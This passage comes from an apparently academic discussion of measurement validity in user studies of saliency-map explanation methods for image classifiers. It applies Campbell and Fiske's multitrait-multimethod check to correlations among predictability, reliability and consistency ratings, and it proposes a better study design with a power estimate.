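Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the third requirement. In a 1934 study, classmates rated children on several traits, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the association test. The scores depended much more on the method of measurement than on the trait. One common cause is the halo effect, in which a good general impression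 of someone raises every rating.

Traits are not distinct in practice if they correlate with each other as highly as repeated measurements of one trait do. The questionnaire by Schuff and colleagues comes close to this limit. Its three aspects correlated at 0.88 to 0.90, while the two statements within each aspect gave a measurement reliability of 0.88 to 0.91. People may experience the three aspects as one feeling, or they may have based all six ratings on a general impression. Because every answer used the same kind of rating scale, the correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

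A halo effect, in which a general liking for heatmaps raises every rating, probably doesn't fully explain the ratings in the text experiment. Heatmaps were associated with higher felt predictability than bar charts but with lower trust, after controlling for the other measures.

The 2021 study measured each criterion in only one way, so it has no correlation to which the first requirement could apply. Its three correlations all compare different criteria, and the tests also differ in other respects:

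| Pair of tests | Kind of answer | Network and images | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and consistency | Both ratings | Different | 0.22 |
| Predictability and reliability | Choice and rating | Same network, same 20 animals | 0.16 |
| Predictability and consistency | Choice and rating | Different | −0.41 |

The two tests that share neither an answer format nor a network have the lowest correlation. This fits the idea that sharing either one makes scores more alike, but the differences between the correlations are far too uncertain to establish it.

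A low correlation is equally hard to interpret. Reliability and consistency might correlate weakly because they are separate qualities of an explanation method, because methods perform differently on a network for birds, or because the reliability scores are mostly noise. Campbell and Fiske add that a correlation near zero can hide two opposite influences, such as negatively related traits and positively related ways of measuring them. For example, maps that reveal strange causes of errors might vary more from photograph to photograph, while a liking for tidy maps might raise both ratings, and the two effects could cancel out.

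To apply the check, researchers would need a rating and a performance task for each criterion, all with the same network and classes:

| Criterion | Rating | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | How clearly does the true class's map stand out? | Pick the true class's map |
| Reliability | Do the maps show why the classifier erred? | Identify a cause that the researchers planted |
| Consistency | Do the maps mark the same part? | Name the part that each map marks, with a score for how often the names match |

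These six measures would give 15 correlations. If the two measures of consistency correlated at 0.7, while the ratings for consistency and reliability correlated at 0.3, that would be good evidence that the consistency score measures something distinct. If the two numbers were reversed, the score would mainly reflect how people use rating scales.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, still recommend the logic of the original check but point out that simple correlations mix real relationships with measurement error. They propose asking several questions for each combination of trait and measurement method, so that a statistical model can separate out the error. The 2021 study had only one question per test, so its error can't be separated this way.

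The line between a trait and a way of measuring it is often unclear. The consistency test uses bird photographs, but researchers could replace them with images of the animals from the other tests without changing the criterion. A reliability test, however, must use misclassified images, because reliability is by definition about errors. Plausibility can be either a trait or a nuisance, depending on the research question. It is the trait of interest to researchers who want to know which maps people will accept, but a nuisance to those who want to know whether maps reveal the classifier's reasons.

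Even with a better design, researchers would need about 29 explanation methods, not nine, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. They could reach that number by testing each method on several networks, but versions of the same method would probably behave alike and so add less information than separate methods.
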